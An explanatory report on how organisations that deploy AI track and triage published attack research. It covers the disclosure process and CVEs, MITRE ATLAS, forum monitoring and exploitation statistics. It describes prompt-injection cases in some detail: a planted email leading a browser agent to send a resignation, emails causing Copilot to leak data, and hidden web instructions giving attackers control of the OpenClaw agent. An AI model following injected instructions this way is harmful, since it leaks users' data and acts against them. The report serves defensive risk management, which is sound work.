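# How organisations monitor AI attack research for enterprise risk management

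## Attack research, safeguards and the organisations that rely on them

AI attack research is published work that shows how to make an AI system act against its safeguards or against the interests of the person using it. Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful action. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, using classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access. Academics, security firms, independent programmers and AI companies all publish attack research, some of it in papers and much of it in blog posts.

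Most organisations that use AI did not build it. A bank, a hospital or a ministry typically buys a model, or a product built on one, from a vendor and uses it on its own customer letters, patient records or case files. That makes it a deploying organisation. It is responsible for what the system does with those files, but it cannot retrain the model and usually cannot look inside it, so published attacks are some of the best evidence it has of how the system might fail. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 29% of companies call themselves fully equipped against AI threats, though Cisco sells security products and has an interest in a low number.

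If an organisation records what it learns from attack research, it does so in a risk register, which lists its risks, their estimated size, who owns each one and what the owner has decided to do. A new finding matters to the organisation when it changes the register, and many findings, including some alarming ones, don't change it.

### An assistant that reads email

An assistant might read an employee's incoming email, look things up in the employee's files and send replies. Its model receives text from several parties at once: standing instructions from the vendor and the employer, a request from the employee, and emails from anyone who knows the address.

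A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. For example, the employee might word a request so that the assistant writes a fraudulent invoice it should have refused to write. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), groups jailbreaks with other attacks carried out by the system's main user. Direct prompt injection belongs to the same group. In this attack, the user types instructions that override those of the people who set the system up, perhaps to make it reveal confidential information.

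An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the AI system, by hiding instructions in content the system will read, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The system may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a case OpenAI found while attacking its own product, the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. An automated attacker planted an email in a test inbox. When the agent later went through the inbox to draft an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks, and noted in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that an agent that gets more done is also a more valuable target.

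The same weakness can leak data. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails, chats and files, pass private data to an outsider. The attacks worked if the recipient later asked Copilot for something legitimate and Copilot retrieved the email while answering, even if the recipient had never opened it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft had closed all three routes by 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attack using them.

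Besides leaks and unwanted messages, NIST describes injections that falsify a summary, disable some of the assistant's functions, or make an email assistant send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the user's address book.

### Misuse of a model and attack on a deployment

Much of the discussion conflates two harms. In the first, a person gets round a model's safeguards to misuse the model, for instance to get help with malware. NIST calls this aim "misuse enablement". In the second, an outsider turns an organisation's own AI system against the organisation, as in the email cases above.

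An organisation that deploys an AI system is directly harmed when that system is attacked. It loses data, messages go out under its name, and its staff have to repair the damage. NIST similarly observes that in indirect prompt injection, a third party mounts the attack and the person harmed is often the system's main user.

When someone misuses a model to attack others, the loss falls first on the people or organisations they attack. A hospital that uses the same model to write appointment letters loses nothing when a stranger jailbreaks it elsewhere. The stranger's malware may later reach the hospital's network, but a hospital that uses no AI faces that risk too. The risk therefore belongs in the risk register under ordinary cyberattack, where better-equipped criminals may justify a larger estimate, and switching AI vendors would not reduce it.

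The names of attack techniques do not reliably show which harm is at stake. A customer who persuades a bank's public chatbot to reveal another customer's details has used a direct attack, and the bank is the victim. A planted document can contain a jailbreak. If a member of the public gets a ministry's chatbot to produce abuse, this is misuse in NIST's sense, but it embarrasses the ministry. Chang and colleagues distinguish AI security, which protects the system from unauthorised use and tampering, from AI safety, which concerns whether the system behaves ethically and reliably, but they warn that attackers often combine the two. A risk register is more useful if it records who loses what, and through which system.

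### How AI weaknesses differ from ordinary software flaws

Organisations already have a routine for handling flaws in ordinary software, and it is natural to want to use it for AI findings too. The routine starts with coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the usual course from discovery and vendor notification to a public patch and an advisory. The advisory is typically a CVE, an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, which gives each known software flaw an identifier. Authorised bodies assign the identifiers, and many of these bodies are suppliers cataloguing flaws in their own products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*.

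The CVE Program says that any publicly disclosed flaw that meets its criteria should get a CVE, however mild, so having one does not show that a flaw is dangerous. Defenders therefore also watch for known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps the best-known list of KEVs, which includes only a small minority of flaws with a CVE.

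Some AI findings pass through this routine without trouble. The security firm Aim Security found EchoLeak, an attack that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The firm withheld the details until June, when the fix was in place, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711, and TechRadar lists SearchLeak, a 2026 attack on the same product, as CVE-2026-42824. But the underlying weakness is of a different kind, and the routine does not fit it well.

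*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, which exploits a well-known flaw in websites, an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this by writing the query so that the database engine treats whatever arrives through the form as data, never as an instruction. They can't do the same with a language model, because it takes in one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and nothing in that process marks which text is instructions and which is data. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or label outside content as outside content. Both measures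 help, but neither gives the model a built-in distinction between instructions and data.

Vendors also expect prompt injection to persist. OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that it is not a problem one solves before moving on. Vendors have some reason to lower expectations, but older research supports their view. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that researchers have spent more than a decade studying doctored images that fool image classifiers and have made little progress on robustness, whereas small code changes are often enough to fix a software flaw. The same paper grants that ordinary computing has a few long-lived flaws that nobody can patch, but such flaws are common in AI.

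AI weaknesses are also probabilistic. The same planted email may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, gives this as a reason coordinated disclosure is hard to apply to AI, since a model has no distinct exploited and unexploited states. Researchers instead report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attack achieves its aim. A low rate can understate the risk from repeated attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 emails.

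A public experiment from 2026 shows that a defence can be strong and its remaining risk still hard to quantify. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an open invitation to email a working assistant and try to extract a secret file. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, with a few lines of security instructions. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. Even if these had been 6,000 independent and equally good attempts, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of about one in 2,000. At that rate, someone sending 1,000 emails would have about a 39% chance of at least one success. The attempts were also not independent. Around the five-hundredth email, the assistant noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, and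 obvious attacks made it warier of other emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval changed the set-up. It was also told not to reply, which kept attackers from working on it over a long exchange. Irarrázaval became much less worried about prompt injection, but still would not give an agent arbitrary permissions and suspects that weaker models would do worse.

Many AI weaknesses never get a CVE. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that identifiers should be assigned to applications and to the software frameworks around a model, because a model's statistical behaviour, including its susceptibility to adversarial input, is not a vulnerability as CVE defines it. Minutes of the CVE Board record a similar view from a working group, which holds that most problems arise in the applications of models and that a draft playbook should settle when something like prompt injection receives an identifier. Maugeri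 (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined the catalogue's entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether the programme could capture such flaws adequately. EchoLeak qualified because it was a leak in a named product that Microsoft could repair. A new jailbreak that works on a model wherever it runs may well not qualify, in which case a security team that relies on matching the CVE list against its inventory will not hear of it. No other catalogue fills this gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds the existing schemes for classifying AI weaknesses incomplete or inconsistent.

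An ordinary software flaw is usually in one product or one shared component. An attack on an AI model may work on several vendors' models, because NIST observes that techniques for getting round safeguards are often common to different models. Many applications also rely on the same few models and can inherit their weaknesses. Brave, itself a browser company, warned that all AI-powered browsers are open to attacks like indirect prompt injection (Fortune, 2025). Before EchoLeak, the programmer and blogger Willison had seen the same kind of leak in a dozen products. Changing vendors may therefore give an organisation less protection than it would against an ordinary software flaw.

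*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports, leaves open whether AI needs a category of its own, because a vendor can file an attack under existing rules if it breaches a traditional security goal. That works for the email assistant, where the result is an ordinary data leak. It works much less well for a tendency of the model itself, which can't be located in the code or removed with a patch.

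### What the organisation has to find out

When a new finding appears, an organisation that deploys AI needs to know whether attackers will use it, whether it affects the organisation's own systems, and whether the vendor has dealt with it. Each question requires different evidence, and a bad answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

People often assume that attackers will use a technique once research shows it works. In a post introducing its search of the public web for hidden instructions, Google reasoned that real adversaries should be expected to exploit these attacks because research had confirmed they were possible. This is a reasonable prediction, and Google ran the search to see how far it had come true. The post also notes that attackers generally weigh costs against benefits. A published technique that works may still not be worth a criminal's time while ordinary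 fraud pays better. That can change, and Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them.

Whether a finding affects the organisation depends on its exposure, meaning the data, permissions and outside content in its own deployment that an attack could reach or use. Willison says the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email assistant that can send replies has all three. A translation tool that uses the same model but has no inbox or outgoing connection has little exposure. David C relays a design rule that a model handling a party's material should hold only that party's privileges. A hospital would not let a stranger who writes to it search its patient records, so its assistant should not be able to search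 them while reading the stranger's email.

The vendor's part is harder to judge from outside. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reports that 36% of AI vendors have no channel for reporting flaws. Even a quick fix may cover less than it appears to. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in 2025, and about eighteen months later Simonovich published three further routes to the same kind of leak in the same product. David C points out that blocking a known attack by its wording achieves little, because there are endless ways to rephrase it. According to Gavish, Google reproduces each newly published attack, assigns it to an owner, generates variants and retrains its defences on them. An organisation can reasonably ask whether its own vendor does anything similar. Some risk will remain in any case, and David C advises those who own it that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it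 may not be a good use for a language model.

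## Collecting and sorting published findings

Before an organisation can decide whether a finding matters, someone there has to learn of it and record it in a form colleagues can use. The work has six steps: choosing sources, collecting from them, removing duplicates, checking the claim, tagging the finding and sending it to an owner. A large bank might divide these steps among a threat intelligence team, while a small ministry might give them all to one security analyst for an afternoon a week, who passes the results to a risk manager. In either case, staff should rule out most findings quickly, with a short note on why they don't apply.

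### Choosing sources

The head of security and a risk manager should draw up the list of sources together, starting from the AI products the organisation uses. The list should fit on a single page and name each source, the person who reads it and what it is meant to cover. It needs some fast sources and some reliable ones, because few sources are both. They should review it every quarter and whenever the organisation adopts a new AI product.

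| Source | Speed | Reliability | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Days on the preprint server arXiv, months at security conferences | Readers can inspect the method; conferences add peer review | Tests often cover older models, or a model without the product around it |
| Vendor advisories | Usually once a fix exists | Good on affected products and versions | Flaws the vendor rejects or fixes silently |
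| Vendor threat reports | Months | First-hand data that outsiders lack | Abuse the vendor did not catch |
| CVE entries | Days to months | Precise, but an entry does not show danger | Most weaknesses of models themselves |
| Incident databases | Weeks or longer | Depends on who reported | Victims who stay silent |
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly | Editors check and classify entries | Findings nobody has submitted |
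| OWASP lists | A year or more between editions | Broad expert agreement | Individual findings |
| Community forums | Hours | Low | Private and non-English channels |
| Industry sharing groups | Hours to days | Good when members report their own incidents | Organisations outside the group |

Vendor advisories can be long delayed (about five months for EchoLeak), so an organisation that relies on them alone is the last to learn of a flaw. Threat reports are slower still, but they contain information that only their publishers can see. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, so it leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to notice.

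The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes ranked lists of the most serious kinds of risk in applications built on language models. An organisation can use these lists to check that it has considered each kind of risk, but they are of little use for following recent developments.

Companies in the same industry warn each other privately through sharing groups, such as the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center for banks. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share threat information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described the law in mid-November as close to expiry. If it lapses, members of these groups may share less.

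Government agencies supply vocabulary, tests and warnings more than a steady feed of new findings. NIST is revising its taxonomy of attacks. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), has a co-author from the UK's AI Security Institute and adds an index of attacks on AI agents. NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December, so the terms may still change. The institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test leading developers' models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes guidance, such as David C's post on prompt injection, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a European database of software flaws.

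The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the KEV list, but its role in newer AI work is unclear. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). By October the White House had an AI task force in which CISA had no visible role (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). Experts warned in a follow-up, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, though a hospital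 would learn little from such reports about attacks on its own email assistant.

### MITRE ATLAS as a working source

ATLAS is a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both sort attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage (such as stealing passwords), and by technique, the method used to achieve it.

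Each technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has a permanent identifier and links to mitigations, which are measures that could prevent it. ATLAS also has case studies. Practical DevSecOps, a training company, explains that these are labelled "incident" if someone observed the attack in the wild and "exercise" if researchers or testers carried it out. A separate maturity label grades the evidence behind each technique. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* offers the whole catalogue as one machine-readable file, so an analyst can compare this month's file with last month's and read only what changed.

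That comparison is worth making every month because MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. ATT&CK is updated less often. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), whose member organisations pay for and take part in shared research, started its Secure AI project in 2024 to spread news of AI vulnerabilities faster through incident sharing, according to Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*.

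Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen contributors to the phase that ended in April 2026. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. The others include the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, Siemens, Microsoft and several security firms. The project helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. The membership matters to readers of the catalogue because banks and a hospital chain have reason to submit the attacks that worry organisations deploying AI, while security firms also have products to sell. Organisations outside the Center can still read everything and submit their own cases.

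MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in ATLAS as of autumn 2025. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists about 101 techniques and 57 case studies for the May 2026 release. If both counts are right, ATLAS gained three or four case studies a month, which one person can easily read.

A monthly release is still too slow for some events, and in February 2026 MITRE tried something faster. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that clears a user's inbox, sends emails, manages a calendar and checks in for flights, in the description of MITRE's *February 2026* (2026). It had become hugely popular within weeks. On 9 February MITRE (2026) published its first ATLAS rapid-response report, on four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February:

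- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and could obtain the passwords and keys for connected applications.
- Researchers showed that a poisoned add-on could run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.
- A researcher found that one click on a malicious link could hand an outsider the whole computer.
- Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a web page with hidden instructions could leave the agent under an attacker's lasting remote control.

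The report linked each case to ATLAS techniques and, where possible, to mitigations. Six days after the latest case, security teams had a common set of names for what had happened and a list of mitigations to try. For three techniques, including the one that lets an attack escape from the agent to the computer itself, the mitigation column reads "Still Under Investigation".

MITRE calls these cases "critical incidents", but in all four the attackers were researchers. MITRE also suggests using a technique's maturity as a stand-in for its real-world likelihood. The four cases show what an attacker could do to OpenClaw users, but they contain no evidence that criminals had done it. An analyst who copies the word "incident" into a risk register will mislead its readers.

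### Collecting by hand and by machine

How often the analyst collects from a source depends on how quickly it changes. Automatic alerts can deliver vendor advisories and CVE entries for the organisation's own products daily. Papers and security news need checking weekly, and ATLAS monthly. The analyst records each item in a dated queue, with a link and one sentence on what the attack achieves. If the analyst can't write that sentence, the item is probably not a finding.

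*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) argues that users on Reddit or the chat service Discord often share ways round a model's safeguards weeks or months before anyone studies them formally, and describes a system built to watch for them. Separate programs poll Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X (formerly Twitter) and security forums every hour. A first filter searches posts for 127 terms, adapted from sources that include ATLAS and the OWASP list for language models. A language model then judges whether each remaining post is relevant to security and how much harm it could do. Finally, the system merges posts that mean nearly the same thing and scores what is left.

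Gasmi and colleagues estimate a daily flow of about 2.1 million posts, of which 43,000 pass the first filter and 2,800 qualify as unique vulnerabilities. Reading those 2,800 at five minutes each would take about 233 hours, or a working day for some thirty people. But the study, which ran from January to May 2025, produced only 352 candidates. Of these, 312 were readable and 198 remained after merging. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures, and only the smaller set is backed by data. Of the 198, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums.

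The design has a score with six parts, among them how long an attack survives vendors' fixes and how fast it spreads. The study used three, each on a scale from 0 to 100 and with equal weight:

score = 0.33 × harm potential + 0.33 × sophistication + 0.33 × community adoption

No finding scored above 47. Gasmi and colleagues take this as a sign that severe attacks are rare in public forums, and suspect that the people who have them keep them private. The formula could also explain the low maximum, since an attack that is harmful but simple and little known can't score much above 33.

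The researchers then tried the 198 findings, in many variations, on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all dating from 2025 or earlier. The models refused 52.9% of the time and gave an ambiguous answer 44.9% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 2.0% of attempts. Most of what the forums offered did little against these models, which is useful to know when someone on a forum claims that a model is "broken".

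It is less clear whether the score can sort findings. Those in the "moderate" band succeeded 16.9% of the time and those in the "low" band 11.3%. Gasmi and colleagues don't explain how both rates can be far above the overall 2.0%. They also adjusted the boundaries between bands after seeing the results. With the original boundaries, the highest-scoring findings had succeeded less often than those just below them, so the team moved the boundaries until higher bands had higher success rates. Their figure of 78% accuracy in telling the bands apart therefore needs testing on new data.

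PrompTrend is a single snapshot, despite the "continuous discovery" in its subtitle, so it can't show that watching forums gives early warning. An organisation could reasonably use PrompTrend's filters to shorten its queue, but it shouldn't use the score to discard anything. Unless it runs a public chatbot or builds its own AI products, it can probably leave forum monitoring to its vendors and spend the time on advisories.

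### Removing duplicates

The analyst should remove duplicates in the same sitting, before anyone checks the findings. Each finding should end up with one record that lists every name it has appeared under. As a practical rule, two reports describe the same finding if they concern the same weakness in the same product and the same repair would fix both.

Names are a poor guide to how many separate threats exist. Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw are all the same assistant, which changed its name twice in four days, according to *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026). A team that searched its computers only for "OpenClaw" in early February could have missed copies from the week before. One name can also cover several problems. Simonovich's ReLeak refers to three separate routes to a data leak, and fixing one does not necessarily close the others.

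Old methods also come back under new names, and catalogues add to the confusion. In its autumn 2025 update, MITRE renamed the ATLAS technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Its OpenClaw report uses the same sentence to describe the weakness behind each of "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", "Drive-by Compromise" and "LLM Prompt Injection", which is that outside content can inject instructions that the agent then carries out. These are separate entries because MITRE sorts techniques by the stage of an attack, and one weakness can serve at several stages. But someone who counts techniques will see three problems, even though a single restriction on what the agent may do with outside content would reduce all of them.

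An old method used against a new product deserves its own record, because the organisation's exposure to that method began when it installed the product.

### Checking the claim

A second person, preferably someone technical, should check the claim. Two working days is a sensible limit for claims about products the organisation uses, and other claims can wait for a weekly session. The checker reads the earliest account available and notes who ran the test, on which product and version, how many attempts the attack took, whether anyone else has reproduced it and what the publisher sells. The checker then writes a sentence on the evidence, or the word "unconfirmed".

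Many claims first appear in social media screenshots that the vendor then disputes. A genuine screenshot may still show the only success in fifty attempts, or a model set up differently from the organisation's. The checker does not need to settle the dispute, and can mark the claim as unconfirmed, ask the vendor about it if the product is in use, and close the record after a month if nobody has reproduced the result. Testing the attack on a live system is a bad idea because a successful attack would be a security incident.

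Security vendors publish much of the useful detail on new attacks, and they have an interest in reporting large numbers. Aviatrix wrote that one OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, exposed over 42,000 installations. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* counted more than 312,000. Flare had searched for machines on which OpenClaw's usual network port was open, which does not show that the software was vulnerable. It also dated the search to February 2025, nine months before OpenClaw's launch, presumably by mistake. According to Conscia, another security company, attackers could exploit the flaw even on installations that were not open to the internet, because the attack arrived through the user's own click. An organisation assessing its risk from this flaw therefore needs to know how many of its own staff had installed OpenClaw, which neither count shows.

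Secondary accounts can introduce errors. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority formally warned against OpenClaw and similar agents. Rankiteo, which publishes automated-looking summaries of security events, first said that OpenClaw had disclosed the issues and only further down identified the regulator as the source. Technique counts also vary between sources. An unsigned guide, *MITRE ATLAS*, gives 84 techniques for version 5.4.0 of the catalogue, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the same number for the November 2025 release. EC-Council, a certification body, gives 170 for mid-2026, probably because it includes sub-techniques. A wrong technique count does no harm, but wrong version numbers and "first seen" dates spread in the same way.

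Sound research can also turn into a false claim by the time it reaches a risk committee. In May 2026, Vassilev published a proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that extends Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems to AI safeguards. NIST, where Vassilev works, summarised the result as showing that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, and concluded that developers should monitor and update continuously. That summary could easily be misreported as "NIST has proved that AI cannot be secured", which NIST expressly denied, as CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails* reported. The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that gets through a fixed defence, which a deploying organisation would have to know.

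### Tagging the finding and sending it to an owner

As soon as the check is done, the analyst tags the record so that colleagues can find it a year later and compare it with others. The most important tag identifies who loses what, because this separates attacks on the organisation's own systems from misuse of a model elsewhere. ATLAS identifiers suit the first kind. They also make records easier to exchange, since CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, provides ATLAS techniques in the format of MISP, a widely used platform for sharing threat data. ATT&CK often fits the second kind better. Its October 2026 edition added AI-focused techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

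The record should also name the exact model and version the researchers tested. Only 16.9% of PrompTrend's attack variations had a success rate above 2% on more than one family of models. NIST has observed that techniques often carry over between models, and this may still hold for the general method, but a result on one vendor's model is weak evidence about another's.

Once a week the risk manager assigns each open record to an owner and notes the owner's name, a date and the decision required. The owner should be the person who runs the affected system, since they can change its permissions or switch it off. If the organisation has no affected system, the risk manager closes the record with a one-line reason, but should reopen it if someone reports real attacks, a fix fails or the organisation buys the affected product. For records that stay open, PrompTrend's planned retests at 7, 30,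 90 and 180 days are a reasonable timetable, although Gasmi and colleagues had not yet run them.

A hospital's record for the third OpenClaw case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the attack achieves | After one click on a malicious link, an outsider controls the OpenClaw agent and the computer it runs on |
| Names and identifiers | OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot; CVE-2026-25253; ATLAS case study AML.CS0050 |
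| Source | MITRE, 9 February 2026; case dated 1 February |
| Who loses what | The hospital: files and passwords on the affected computer, and any account connected to the agent |
| Evidence | A researcher's demonstration. Flare reports attacks on OpenClaw users in general; nobody here has yet checked whether they involved this flaw |
| Published severity | 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws (Conscia) |
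| Fix | Version 2026.1.29 (Conscia, Aviatrix) |
| Own use | Not approved, but staff may have installed it themselves |
| Owner and task | Head of workplace IT: search all staff computers for the three names within two working days, then remove or update any copies |
| Next review | In 7 days, or on news of real attacks using this flaw |

The next step depends on the line about the hospital's own use of the software. If the search finds no copies, the hospital can close the record that week despite its high severity score. If it finds a copy on a computer with access to patient files, the hospital has to update the software and then find out whether an outsider got into the computer before the update.

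## How often published software flaws are exploited

The hospital's OpenClaw record is based on a researcher's demonstration, which does not show whether criminals will use the same attack. For ordinary software, the CVE catalogue of published flaws goes back to 1999, and several organisations track which of these flaws attackers have used. If demonstrated techniques usually ended up in real attacks, these data should show it.

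Only a small minority of published software flaws are known to have been exploited. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits (code or methods that take advantage of a flaw), had confirmed attacks on just 1% of the flaws published in 2025 (Bettini, 2026, *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk*). VulnCheck benefits from a low figure because it sells help in identifying that 1%, but its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) is also much longer than the one kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list in 2025, while CISA added 245.

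### What the VulnCheck figures measure

VulnCheck adds a flaw to its list when it first finds evidence of exploitation, either in other organisations' reports or on its own "canaries", which are vulnerable machines it puts online to attract attackers. Of the 884 flaws it added in 2025, 47.7% (about 422) had 2025 identifiers, which is roughly where the 1% comes from. The rest were older flaws that attackers had only now started exploiting.

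Garrity (2026) found in *State of Exploitation 2026* that attackers were already exploiting 28.96% of the 884 exploited flaws on or before the day the CVE was published. That percentage covers only exploited flaws and amounts to about 256 of them, in a year when 39,638 new CVEs had been published by the end of October. Garrity uses the publication date as a stand-in for when defenders learn of a flaw, and warns that not every same-day case is a zero-day, meaning a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists.

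VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the same-day share at 23.43% for the first half of 2026. It also tracks a KEV-to-CVE ratio:

ratio = flaws first seen exploited in a period ÷ CVEs published in that period

The ratio of exploited flaws to new CVEs fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while new CVEs grew by 45%. The lower ratio therefore does not mean that attackers became less active.

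### Why the ratio is not a flaw's chance of exploitation

Most of the flaws in the ratio's numerator are not in its denominator. Of the 495 in the numerator, 148 had been public for more than a year before they were first attacked. A flaw published in June 2026 may likewise first be attacked in 2028, in which case it will count towards the 2028 ratio.

The ratio also depends on how many flaws are published. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,302 new CVEs in January 2026 and 16,949 in October, a surge consistent with the arrival of AI tools that find flaws. If attackers still began exploiting about 82 flaws a month, as they did in the first half of the year, October's ratio would be about 0.5%, but organisations would be no safer. Flaws found with AI have so far been exploited about as often as others. VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, though many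 of these flaws are recent.

Following a single batch of flaws for a fixed time gives a figure closer to a probability. Roughly 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, about 0.6% of the batch. Longer periods and looser definitions give higher figures. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, found exploitation activity against 6.4% of all CVEs published up to the end of 2022. Their data covered six and a half years and included every recorded attempt, even those that failed or targeted machines without the flaw.

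An average is also a poor guide to the risk that a particular flaw poses to one organisation. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and a large share of those were in WordPress plugins. An organisation without such a website can ignore them. Attackers also rarely use the same flaw against a large share of organisations. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5% of exploits hit more than one in ten organisations.

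### Estimating the chance for a single flaw

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE a score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that someone will observe exploitation activity against the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the scores free of charge and updates them daily. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* notes that each flaw also gets a percentile, which ranks it against other flaws. Most flaws score very low, so a flaw in a high percentile may still have a small chance of exploitation.

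Jacobs and colleagues describe how the third version works. Its 1,477 inputs include:

- whether exploit code is public, and where;
- whether the flaw is on lists such as CISA's, or in the tools that security testers use;
- how often people mention it on Twitter;
- the vendor, the type of flaw, its age and its technical description.

The developers paired these inputs with 6.4 million observations from intrusion detection systems and decoy machines, each recording that someone had tried to exploit a given flaw on a given day. They then trained a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. To test the model, they scored every flaw as of 1 December 2022, and the predicted probabilities closely matched what happened over the next 30 days. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions, was 0.016, while giving every flaw the same average probability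 would have scored about 0.04. EPSS is now on its fifth version, released in June 2026. Empirical Security, which produces the scores, describes this version in *EPSS V5 Is Here* as a 23% improvement on the fourth.

Published exploit code had the largest average effect on the score of any class of input. This seems to contradict *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021), which reports that several earlier studies repeatedly got poor results, with many false alarms, when they tried to predict exploits from the mere existence of a proof of concept. One reason is that a proof of concept, which is code showing that a flaw is real, often just crashes the program, and turning a crash into control of a computer takes further work. Suciu and colleagues were predicting whether a working exploit would appear. Whether anyone then uses it in an attack also depends on other things,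 such as how quickly people install the fix.

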